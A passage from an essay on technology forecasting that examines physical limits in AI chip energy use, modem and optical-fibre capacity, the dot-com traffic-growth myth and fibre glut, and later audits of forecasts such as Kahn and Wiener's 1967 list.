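The ceiling applied to a single *core*, the part of a processor that carries out one sequence of instructions. Designers got around it by using more cores. If they lower a core's clock speed and voltage by 20% each, its power use falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or 51%, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and do 1.6 times as much work.

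Adding cores only helps if the work can be divided, however. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) described the end of exponential growth in single-processor performance as the end of an era, and called for new ways of programming. There was no good way around the ceiling for software that nobody could divide.

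Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, are unusually easy to split into calculations that run at the same time. Most of their arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and each number in the result can be calculated separately. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they were originally built to calculate many pixels at once. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, released its V100 GPU in 2017 and its H100 in 2022. *Dense throughput*, the rate of arithmetic when a chip skips no zeros, rose from 125 trillion to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second between the two, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026). Clock speed rose only from about 1.5 gigahertz to 1.8, so both chips have a lower clock speed than a desktop processor of 2005. Most of the throughput gain came from circuits specialised for multiplying grids of numbers,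 since throughput on the GPU's general-purpose cores grew much less.

AI developers also used more chips at once and ran them for longer. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A forecaster in 2005 could have correctly predicted that clock speeds would stall and still badly underestimated AI by assuming that total computing power would stall too.

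The 130-watt limit has moved as well. It reflected what buyers would pay to cool a chip, and the owners of AI data centres will pay for much more. NVIDIA's B200 can draw 1,000 watts. Even so, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, show that heavy AI workloads routinely reach this cap, at which point the chip slows its own clock. The time a task takes then depends on the energy it needs:

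time ≈ energy ÷ power cap

They tested this by rewriting a large matrix multiplication program to move less data around the chip. Their version took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in NVIDIA's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.2% sooner. When power limits an AI chip's speed, the chip can get faster only by using less energy per operation.

### How little energy an operation can use

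In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which reduces its disorder. Total disorder cannot decrease under the second law of thermodynamics, so the erasure must release heat into the surroundings. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

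Current chips are far above it. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin GPUs at 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations a second in training, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ at 16 bits. Dividing the power by these rates gives the last two rows below, in attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules). These figures include the site's cooling and networking but assume peak speed, which real workloads do not reach.

| Event | Energy (attojoules) |
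|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, Landauer's bound | 0.003 |
| Switching a transistor reliably, practical minimum | 0.4 |
| Switching a current transistor | 30–50 |
| One 4-bit operation, estimated limit for silicon | about 210 |
| One 4-bit operation, Rubin site | about 71,000 |
| One 16-bit operation, Rubin site | about 625,000 |

The Rubin site's 4-bit figure is a factor of about 25 million from Landauer's bound, but the two are not directly comparable because one arithmetic operation changes many bits (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026). A transistor also needs a margin against thermal noise. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum for reliable switching at about 100 kT, well over a hundred times Landauer's bound.

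Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them, using a range of values for each input. For example, a 4-bit operation might need between 30 and 3,000 switches, and the supply voltage might fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They sampled from these ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The standard deviation is about a factor of five in either direction.

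Ho and colleagues assumed that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one. Based on NVIDIA's ratings for Rubin, the fraction is about a ninth. By the same central estimate, the Rubin site's 4-bit arithmetic could still become about 340 times more efficient, although cooling and networking account for part of that gap.

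Other estimates leave much less room. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the typical floor for conventional silicon at about 100,000 attojoules per operation and describes the best systems as approaching it. The Rubin site's rated energy per operation is already below that floor at 4-bit precision but six times the floor at 16-bit. An energy floor per operation therefore means little unless the forecaster also specifies the operation's numerical precision.

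Mamaluy and colleagues, who develop simulations of new devices, make a stronger argument for pessimism. The US Department of Energy's roadmap aims to make microelectronics 100 times more efficient within a decade and 1,000 times within two. The researchers argue that better digital switches alone cannot deliver the gains AI needs, because a single multiply-and-add takes thousands of switching events and supply voltages have effectively stopped falling. They favour analogue circuits, which do the same job with a handful of charge transfers but would need transistors designed for a different purpose.

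The disagreement is mostly about how much the transistor can improve. At today's 30 to 50 attojoules per switch, Ho and colleagues' central limit would allow only four to seven switches per operation, but even their leanest multiplier needs 30. Their estimate therefore relies on switches that use much less energy, which requires lower voltages. Voltage reductions stalled in the 2000s, so their factor of 207 looks more like an optimistic bound than a forecast.

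The limit Ho and colleagues describe also depends on chip design. They exclude analogue and optical computing, chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, and *reversible* computing, which recovers most of the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat. Reversible computers could in principle avoid even Landauer's bound, which applies only to erasing information. None of these alternatives yet competes with GPUs for training large models.

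Much of the recent progress has come from lower-precision arithmetic. The Rubin site performs about 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, against 1.4 × 10¹² for an H100. This comparison understates the improvement because the H100 figure covers only the chip, but moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic brought a much larger gain. Precision cannot keep falling for long, since a number needs at least one bit. NVIDIA is now adding hardware that skips values close to zero, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

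The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, the remaining factor of 340 would be used up in about 17 years, and an error of one standard deviation would move that date by about five years. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so developers have to cover most of its growth with more chips and electricity long before silicon reaches this limit.

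## Telephone lines and optical fibre: capacity limits and a false shortage

Chips still use far more energy than physics requires. Telephone modems, by contrast, came within about 7% of a theoretical limit in the 1990s, and home internet connections then became hundreds of times faster over the same wires.

Claude Shannon set out the theory behind that limit in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For a line with random noise, the formula is

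capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

*Capacity* is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a line can carry data with arbitrarily few errors. *Bandwidth* is the range of frequencies the line carries, in hertz, and signal and noise are both measured as power. An ordinary telephone call used about 3,100 hertz. On a good line, the signal was about 3,160 times as strong as the noise. Engineers write this ratio as 35 decibels (dB), where each 10 dB is a factor of ten. The base-2 logarithm of 1 plus the ratio is about 11.6, so the capacity is 3,100 × 11.6, or about 36,000 bits per second (36 kbit/s).

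A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. A line with 3,100 hertz of bandwidth can carry 6,200 independent voltage readings a second. Noise blurs each reading, so the receiver can tell apart only about 56 levels. This is the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio of 3,160, because power varies with the square of voltage. One level out of 56 conveys 5.8 bits, so 6,200 readings a second again give about 36,000 bits a second.

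Doubling the bandwidth doubles the capacity if the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, but doubling the signal's power adds only one bit per second for each hertz, a 9% improvement on this line.

### Faster modems on the same wires

The formula is exact, but its inputs can change. Fred Goldstein, in the newsgroup post *Re: Hayes' New Modem* (1994), recalled that people often put the limit of a phone line at about 26 kbit/s, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB. By 1994 telephone companies had replaced much of their equipment with digital switches, which reduced the noise on lines, and Goldstein thought the limit was closer to 40 kbit/s. The last conventional modems reached 33.6 kbit/s on very good lines.

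Digital switching also created most of the noise that remained. The telephone exchange measured the voltage on a caller's line 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 255 levels, so it could send the result as an eight-bit number. Modem designers treated the rounding errors as random noise when they applied Shannon's formula.

*An Equalizer Design Technique for the PCM Modem* (Ayanoglu, Dagdeviren and colleagues, 1998) explains how "56k" modems avoided this noise. Internet providers had begun to connect to the telephone network digitally, so a provider could send the eight-bit numbers itself. The exchange near the customer turned each number into the matching voltage. Nothing needed rounding, so the customer's modem only had to recognise which level had arrived. The new ceiling was 8,000 × 8, or 64 kbit/s, and using seven of the eight bits gives 56 kbit/s. Uploads gained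 less, because the exchange still had to measure and round the signal from the customer's modem.

Ayanoglu and colleagues write that the conventional Shannon limit "disappears" in this arrangement. Shannon's theorem holds for every design, but engineers had been applying it to a connection with a rounding step in the middle, which the new connection didn't have. The 36 kbit/s figure was therefore a limit of the earlier design. Bell Labs demonstrated a prototype in 1993, before Goldstein wrote his post.

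*Digital subscriber line* (DSL) increased the other input, bandwidth. Copper telephone wire can carry frequencies far above those of a voice. Lin, Chen and Hsing note in *Video on Phone Lines* (1995) that the limit was mainly in the equipment at each end, where switches were designed for signals below 4,000 hertz. Telephone companies had also added coils to long lines, which improved speech but blocked higher frequencies. About a quarter of the regional Bell companies' more than 100 million lines had these coils.

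The first widespread version, ADSL, used frequencies from about 25,000 hertz to 1.1 million, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association. It divided this range into up to 256 narrow channels, so that a modem could send more data on the clear ones and less on the noisy ones. Its top speed was 8 million bits per second (8 Mbit/s), more than 200 times the old limit. ADSL sent fewer bits per hertz than the best voice modems, about 8 instead of 11, so all of the gain came from using about 300 times as much bandwidth.

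High frequencies fade quickly in copper, so later versions of DSL needed shorter wires. Telephone companies ran fibre to a cabinet or basement near the customer and used copper for the rest. *DSL's ongoing efficient enablement of the internet continues…long live DSL!* (Cioffi, Chow and Kerpez, 2017) lists top speeds of 25 and 50 Mbit/s for the next two generations. Cancelling the interference between neighbouring lines then raised speeds to several hundred Mbit/s. Cioffi, Chow and Kerpez run a company that sells DSL software, and their suggestion that copper might one day carry a trillion bits per second rests on theory and a few measurements. But about 500 million lines used DSL in 2017, two decades after the telephone wire had supposedly reached its limit.

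A forecaster in 1994 could have foreseen that home connections would become faster than voice modems allowed, because an American standards committee had chosen the transmission method for ADSL in mid-1993, with a target of up to 6 Mbit/s. Forecasts based on the voice modem's limit were right about voice modems but badly underestimated how fast people could connect from home.

### Why more light stops helping

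An optical fibre carries data as light through a thread of glass. Most long-distance systems use a band of frequencies about 5 terahertz (5 trillion hertz) wide, according to Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change*. That is more than a billion times the bandwidth of a telephone call, and for decades engineers treated a fibre's capacity as practically unlimited.

Light fades as it travels, so long links have an amplifier every 80 kilometres or so, and each amplifier adds noise. Shannon's formula suggests that stronger light should overcome this noise. But intense light slightly changes how fast light travels through the glass, which is called the *Kerr effect*. A fibre carries many signals at once, each at its own wavelength, and this effect makes them distort one another.

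This distortion grows with the cube of the power, as Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues (2016), in *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch*, describe. Doubling the power multiplies it by eight. Suppose the amplifiers add 1 unit of noise, and a signal of 150 units causes half a unit of distortion:

| Signal power | Amplifier noise | Distortion | Signal ÷ (noise + distortion) | Bits per second per hertz |
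|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 0.06 | 71 | 6.2 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 6.7 |
| 300 | 1 | 4 | 60 | 5.9 |
| 600 | 1 | 32 | 18 | 4.3 |

The link works best at the power where distortion equals half the amplifier noise. Any more power makes it worse. Light can carry separate signals in two polarisations (directions in which the wave vibrates), so a fibre with these figures could carry 5 trillion × 6.7 × 2, or about 67 trillion bits per second (67 Tbit/s).

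In 2008, René-Jean Essiambre and colleagues at Bell Labs published a general way to calculate this peak, which became known as the *nonlinear Shannon limit*. According to Nokia Bell Labs' *A limit within a limit*, the method let researchers calculate for the first time how much they could still gain from a given technique.

### The capacity crunch

Experiments were already approaching the peak, and traffic was growing exponentially. Andrew Chraplyvy of Bell Labs gave a talk in 2009 called "The coming capacity crunch", and the name stuck. Researchers at the time expected demand to exceed the capacity of existing fibre systems within about a decade.

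Peter Winzer, also of Bell Labs, gave Gazettabyte a more detailed forecast in the mid-2010s. He put the limit of a fibre at about 75 Tbit/s. Systems sold in 2010 could carry 10 Tbit/s, and he assumed that traffic in the core of the network would grow by 30 to 40% a year. On that basis, carriers would need 200 Tbit/s systems by 2021 and 1,000 Tbit/s systems by 2028.

The date of the crunch depends heavily on the growth rate. At 40% a year, 10 Tbit/s in 2010 becomes about 400 Tbit/s in 2021, which would fill more than five fibres. At 20%, it becomes 74 Tbit/s, which just fits into one. Winzer acknowledged that established telephone companies had plenty of fibre and that their traffic was growing by only 20 to 30% a year. He expected the large internet companies, whose traffic was growing by 80 to 100%, to run out first.

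Researchers also disagreed about whether the limit was absolute. In Fibre Systems' *Harnessing the nonlinear communication regime*, Polina Bayvel of University College London called the name a misnomer. Shannon's formula assumes that noise is random and independent of the signal, but the signal itself causes much of the distortion in a fibre. A receiver can therefore use a model of the fibre to work backwards from the light it receives and remove some of the distortion. Marco Secondini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa said that treating distortion as random noise gives an achievable rate rather than a maximum, and that nobody knows the true capacity of a fibre. Ellis and colleagues agree that the calculated figure is only a lower bound.

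Secondini and Bayvel are right about the mathematics, but correcting the distortion has gained little in practice. The amplifiers' random noise also interacts with the signal, in ways no receiver can predict. Software that simulates the light's journey in reverse can use more power than it saves. In one experiment, researchers sent light from London to Southampton and back, with an optical device halfway that made the return trip undo the distortion. This let them raise the signal power by 1 dB, or 26%. In the table above, a 26% better signal-to-noise ratio would add a third of a bit per hertz, a gain of 5%. Alex Alvarado of Eindhoven University of Technology, who designs signals for distorting fibres, hoped to double transmission rates. At 40% annual growth, even doubling them would postpone the capacity crunch by only two years.

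### More fibres and wider bands

The forecasters were mostly right about the fibre's capacity limit. By 2024 manufacturers could fit little more data into the usual 5 terahertz of bandwidth, according to Brian Smith of Lumentum, which makes optical components. But networks kept growing despite the expected shortage, because carriers could add bandwidth and fibres.

Equipment makers started using a second band next to the first, which doubled the spectrum to 10 terahertz. Smith calculated that the extra spectrum on a full fibre would last two or three years if traffic grew by 30% a year, and that carriers would then need several pairs of fibres side by side. Bell Labs had worked on special fibres with several cores, but by 2019 interest in them had weakened and the industry was turning to ordinary fibres in parallel. Traffic growth had also slowed in many places. A 2023 study estimated it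 at 25 to 45% a year, depending on the region.

Ellis and colleagues expected this outcome in 2016 and compared it with the move from faster processors to processors with more cores. They saw the crunch more as a problem of cost than as a sudden halt. Each new generation of equipment had sent more data through the same fibre, using less energy per bit. A second copy of the same system costs about as much as the first and uses as much energy, so lighting parallel fibres gets around the capacity limit but loses much of the saving that carriers had come to expect.

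They also said their forecast would change if someone developed a fibre that had very little Kerr effect and lost no more light than glass. No such fibre existed in 2016.

### Light in air

Light loses about 0.14 decibels per kilometre in the best glass fibres, a figure that had barely improved in almost four decades (Physics World, *New hollow-core fibres break a 40-year limit on light transmission*, 2025). Tiny irregularities frozen into the glass scatter the light, and no manufacturer can remove them all, so scattering sets a fundamental limit for glass.

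A *hollow-core fibre* avoids it by guiding light through air inside a ring of thin glass tubes. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) reports that its loss fell from 0.65 dB per kilometre in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022 and then to 0.091. At 0.091, 12% of the light remains after 100 kilometres, compared with 4% in the best solid-glass fibre. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) gives a new minimum of 0.040, about what earlier modelling had predicted for an optimised design.

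Air also has almost no Kerr effect. *Protection Switching in Hybrid Hollow-Core and Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) gives a Kerr coefficient about 1,300 times smaller than in standard fibre. Distortion depends on the square of this coefficient, so at the same power the distortion would be less than a millionth as strong. In the earlier example, the best power would rise about 120-fold, but capacity would only double, from 6.7 to 13.5 bits per hertz, because Shannon's formula is logarithmic. Even this doubling is optimistic, since amplifiers would have to supply far more power.

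Extra bandwidth could matter more. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed research team builds hollow-core cable with lowest signal loss recorded* reports losses below 0.2 dB per kilometre across 66 terahertz, more than six times the combined width of the two bands that carriers use now. Carriers would need new amplifiers to use it. Hollow-core fibre also scatters very little light backwards, so one fibre can carry traffic in both directions at the same wavelength. In November 2026 Chinese engineers sent 64 Tbit/s each way over a 1,007-kilometre link, which Global Times' *China completes world's 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* (2026) describes as twice the capacity of the best solid fibres.

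The signal crossed that link in 3.43 milliseconds, about 2% longer than light would take in a vacuum. Signals in glass take almost 50% longer. Hollow-core fibre therefore leaves almost no room for further increases in transmission speed, and no later design can repeat the gain.

The supply of hollow-core fibre is now the bottleneck. Microsoft planned in late 2024 to install 15,000 kilometres of it within two years, according to RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing*. But *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) reports that analysts at CRU, a market research firm, expect cost and limited production to delay large-scale use for years. Carriers may not need to replace all their existing fibre, because *When Less is More* (Tornatore, 2026) found in network models that using hollow-core fibre in both directions on 40 to 60% of links could let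 a network carry up to 70% more traffic.

### Traffic that doubled every three months

Ten years before the capacity crunch, telecommunications companies made the opposite error and built for demand that did not exist. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that the US fibre supply could not meet demand in the next few years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a similar figure in a book.

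In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year. Over the six years from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would grow by a factor of 16⁶, or almost 17 million.

The National Science Foundation paid for the American backbone, the main long-distance part of the internet, until the end of 1994, so there were good records of its traffic. The backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Multiplying by 16 million gives 240 million terabytes a month. Odlyzko generously assumed 500 million internet users worldwide. At that volume, each would have needed about 1.5 Mbit/s around the clock, enough for reasonably good video. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28 kbit/s. They were usually online for less than an hour a day and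 averaged about 5 kbit/s while connected. Averaged over a whole day, that is about 200 bits per second, some 7,000 times less than the claim required.

Some people replied that network capacity, not traffic, was growing this fast. In 1994, the backbone had slightly more capacity than two coast-to-coast links of 45 Mbit/s. A 17 million-fold increase would have required the equivalent of more than 600,000 links of 2.5 Gbit/s, far more than all the existing fibre could carry.

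Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, tested another version of the claim, by the internet provider UUNet, whose capacity was supposedly growing eightfold a year. At the end of 2000 the company had enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Six years of eightfold growth is a factor of about 262,000, so its entire network in 1994 would have amounted to one mile of such line. (Odlyzko's slides use seven years of growth by mistake and get an eighth of a mile.)

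This kind of check requires only a growth rate, a starting point and a rough estimate of how much each user could consume. It would work equally well on demand forecasts for AI computing.

### Where the figure came from

For a short time, traffic really had grown that fast. Odlyzko's estimates for the American backbone in December of each year are:

| Year | Terabytes per month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
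| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Traffic grew almost 100-fold in 1995 and 1996, as the web spread, doubling about every three and a half months. From 1996 to 2000 it grew 13-fold to 23-fold, roughly doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s. At the rate Crowe cited, it would have grown at least 4,000-fold in those four years.

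The figures after 1994 are much less certain than earlier ones. Most internet providers kept their traffic secret, and Odlyzko says the evidence for his estimate is often circumstantial. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated that traffic grew about 200% a year, or tripled. Even this was far below the 700 to 1,500% that a doubling every three or four months implies.

The Swiss academic network SWITCH provides a good test of whether a shortage of capacity was holding demand back, as a defender of the myth could have argued. Its link to the United States was badly congested in 1998. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity that December, the connection became faster, but traffic rose only briefly before returning to its usual rate of growth. Over almost five years, traffic on the link grew by 88% a year while capacity grew by 165%. One network is a small sample, but Odlyzko found similar growth at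 many other institutions.

### The fibre glut

In Odlyzko's view, the myth helped inflate the share prices of optical companies, because carriers could expect almost unlimited profits if demand was outrunning supply. By 2001 he said in his slides that there was a fibre glut, which would take a long time to absorb. If traffic had kept doubling every year, it would have taken about another 13 years to reach the level that Crowe's figure implied for 2000. Growth later slowed to about 40% a year, so it took even longer.

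Global Crossing, which built transatlantic cables, based its business plan on a correct forecast that traffic would double every year, but it also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, ships and permits. Instead, companies that expected much faster growth laid their own cables, and prices collapsed. Global Crossing, which had also expanded expensively on land, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

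Nobody has published reliable figures on how much of the surplus fibre carriers later used. One widely repeated estimate puts the share of fibre in use in 2002 at only 2.7%. Some spare fibre is normal, because extra strands cost little once a trench is open. But much of the fibre laid around 2000 probably never carried any traffic, because better fibre came onto the market before carriers needed the older strands. The pipes laid for the fibre were more useful. Carriers had often buried four and filled only one, and some later pulled newer fibre through the empty ones.

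## Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts of 1967, and later scoring of technology forecasts

Telecommunications forecasters predicted traffic that never came, and ten years later they predicted a capacity crunch that carriers avoided. Famous cases like these can't show which error is more common, because people remember them for being wrong. A long list of recorded forecasts, all later scored by someone else, is better evidence.

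The best-known list of this kind appeared in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, which studied the long-term future. The list named 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century, from home video recorders to human hibernation.

Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts came true on time, according to Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) describes the scoring in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight experts independently rated every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not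 yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule was fairly strict, since a forecast would fail with an average of 2.125 if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed on plainly worded ones, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but disagreed on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Among others who scored the same list, the futurist Andy Hines found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close, while Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 of the 100 as having come true.

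All of these scores are far below what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the main hundred above 83%. Without the second list, their remark about agreement could mean only that they thought each innovation had a good chance. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list headed "very likely".

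### What stopped the failures

The four forecasts that Albright's panel rated highest were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four lowest were two versions of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

Nuclear excavation was physically possible, but law and lack of demand stopped it. An American test in Nevada in 1962 dug a crater about 100 metres deep, and the Soviet Union later set off more than 100 nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. But a 1963 treaty banned explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, and few people wanted a canal or a gas field made this way.

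Missile defence failed mainly because of cost. Interceptors exist, but an attacker can usually add warheads and decoys for less than the defender spends on stopping them. A 1972 treaty also limited how many interceptors the United States and the Soviet Union could deploy. Human hibernation is harder to classify. Ground squirrels hibernate, so no law of physics rules it out for a mammal. But nobody has worked out how to do it safely in people, and money alone would not have solved that by 2000.

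The economist John Kay adds a case of missing demand, automated grocery and department stores, which he considered technically feasible but unwanted.

Individual flying platforms, also on the list, came closest to a physical limit. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2024), calculated the fuel needed by the Rocket Belt, a device of the early 1960s that flew for 21 seconds. It burned almost a litre a second, so a half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes. The true figure would be higher, because lifting that fuel takes more fuel. Evans says that only a change in the laws of physics could have improved the belt, and that engineers knew this in 1962. He is right about the rocket, which has to carry everything it burns. But a jet engine takes its oxygen from the air and can fly for minutes on a load that a person can carry, so even here the limit came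 from the design. Jet packs were then held back by cost, noise and danger.

### Why forecasts about computing did better

Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to the fact that the components were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and anyone could see it. Cheaper components also let more people experiment with them, which helped the trend continue.

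A fast trend also makes the date of an innovation less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a component must become ten times cheaper than a forecaster thought before some product is worth making. If the cost falls by 39% a year, as the cost of transistors did, the product arrives less than five years late. If the cost falls by 2% a year, it arrives 114 years late. So computing forecasts could be roughly right even though the yearly price of a transistor was hard to predict. The argument only works while the trend lasts, and the trend behind forecasts of 29-gigahertz processors did not last.

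Easier questions may account for part of the 80%. Many large firms already had computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use" was a safer forecast than hibernation. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts at the time on the same hundred innovations, so there is no baseline for how obvious each one was.

Still, a separate set of forecasts showed the same pattern. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though their data could not explain why. A later tournament on existential risk also provides evidence in favour of extending trends. Individual forecasters there failed to beat a simple extrapolation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, although many of the questions concerned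 things that change slowly.

### Larger audits

Fye and colleagues used a project for the US Department of Defense that had checked about 300 forecasts. Only two of the nine attributes they tested made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts seemed better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

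Co-author Carie Mullins then enlarged the sample. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were again the most accurate.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used documents chosen by the funder Open Philanthropy that contained forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of these documents and checked 435. A forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1972 document predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370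 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast looked 28 years ahead, which allowed an error of 8.4 years, so it counted as a success.

Overall, 35% succeeded. The economy was the hardest subject, at 18%, while technology reached 37% and population 41%. After Mullins removed 12 extreme errors, the main methods compared as follows:

| Method | Forecasts | Came true on time | Came true at any time |
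|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Extending a trend described in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Computer or economic models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Here the experts did worst even at predicting whether an event would happen, the opposite of what Fye and colleagues had found. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. The three documents that extended numerical trends had success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, which differ more than the rates for most of the methods do. The results in the table may therefore reflect the particular documents as much as the forecasting methods.

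Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time. The statistics don't support this, because her test could show that a method was worse than guessing but not that it was better. The experts also scored below 21%.

Mullins found that accuracy did not depend on the horizon, with success rates of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty, but the 30% rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error. A ten-year forecast gets a window of 7 years and a thirty-year forecast a window of 19. By her own figures, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. Measured against chance, the shorter forecasts were much better, in line with the earlier audits. Kahn and Wiener did only slightly better than chance. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from their book, including some on population and work, and 12 of them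 (38%) succeeded, while a random guess 33 years ahead would have succeeded 35% of the time.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. His 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, found that it is hard to learn from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to score. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and few expected anyone to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser also objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen, which can cause a correct forecast to be scored as a failure. Under her rule, a 1967 forecast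 that an innovation would arrive "by 2000" failed if the innovation arrived in 1985.

### Too early or too late?

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. This finding is compatible with the fact that many of Kahn and Wiener's innovations have yet to appear, because an error in years can only be calculated for an event that has a date. In Mullins's data, 236 events had a date, and nearly 190 forecasts were left out of the comparison.

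If the dated errors split evenly and all the undated forecasts count as too optimistic, about 70% of the forecasts were too optimistic. That is an upper bound, because some undated forecasts predicted things like a steady growth rate, and these can be wrong without any event being late. But an even split among the events that happened is weak evidence of how likely a predicted event is to be delayed indefinitely.

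Two thirds of what the RAND experts predicted in 1964 had not happened by the time Mullins checked, but what did happen came about six years sooner than they expected, on average. Some of those early arrivals are doubtful because the experts' wording was loose enough to cover things that already existed. For example, they expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, which dates from 1942, already fit that description.

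### The forecasts that nobody audited

None of the forecasts Mullins checked was a prediction that something would *not* happen before a given date. The audits therefore measure how often people expected too much or misjudged a date, but not how often a declared limit, such as Scott's voltage ceiling or the 1.44-micron limit in lithography, turns out to be real.

The scoring studies also contain little about constraints. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable. Mullins set aside only eight of the 769 forecasts for being causal or too vague, so few seem to have come with a reason attached, although the reason may have appeared elsewhere in the document. Kahn and Wiener's list has the same gap. Its entry on missile defence predicts that it will be inexpensive but doesn't specify what would have to become cheaper, so a reader in 1980 could not have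 checked whether the forecast was on course.

A forecaster with a general theory still needs to know the particular constraint. Dan Luu scored the records of several well-known futurists and found that those who applied one big idea, such as the importance of Moore's law, to every subject generally did poorly, whether or not the idea was right. Poor forecasters also tended not to review their past mistakes.

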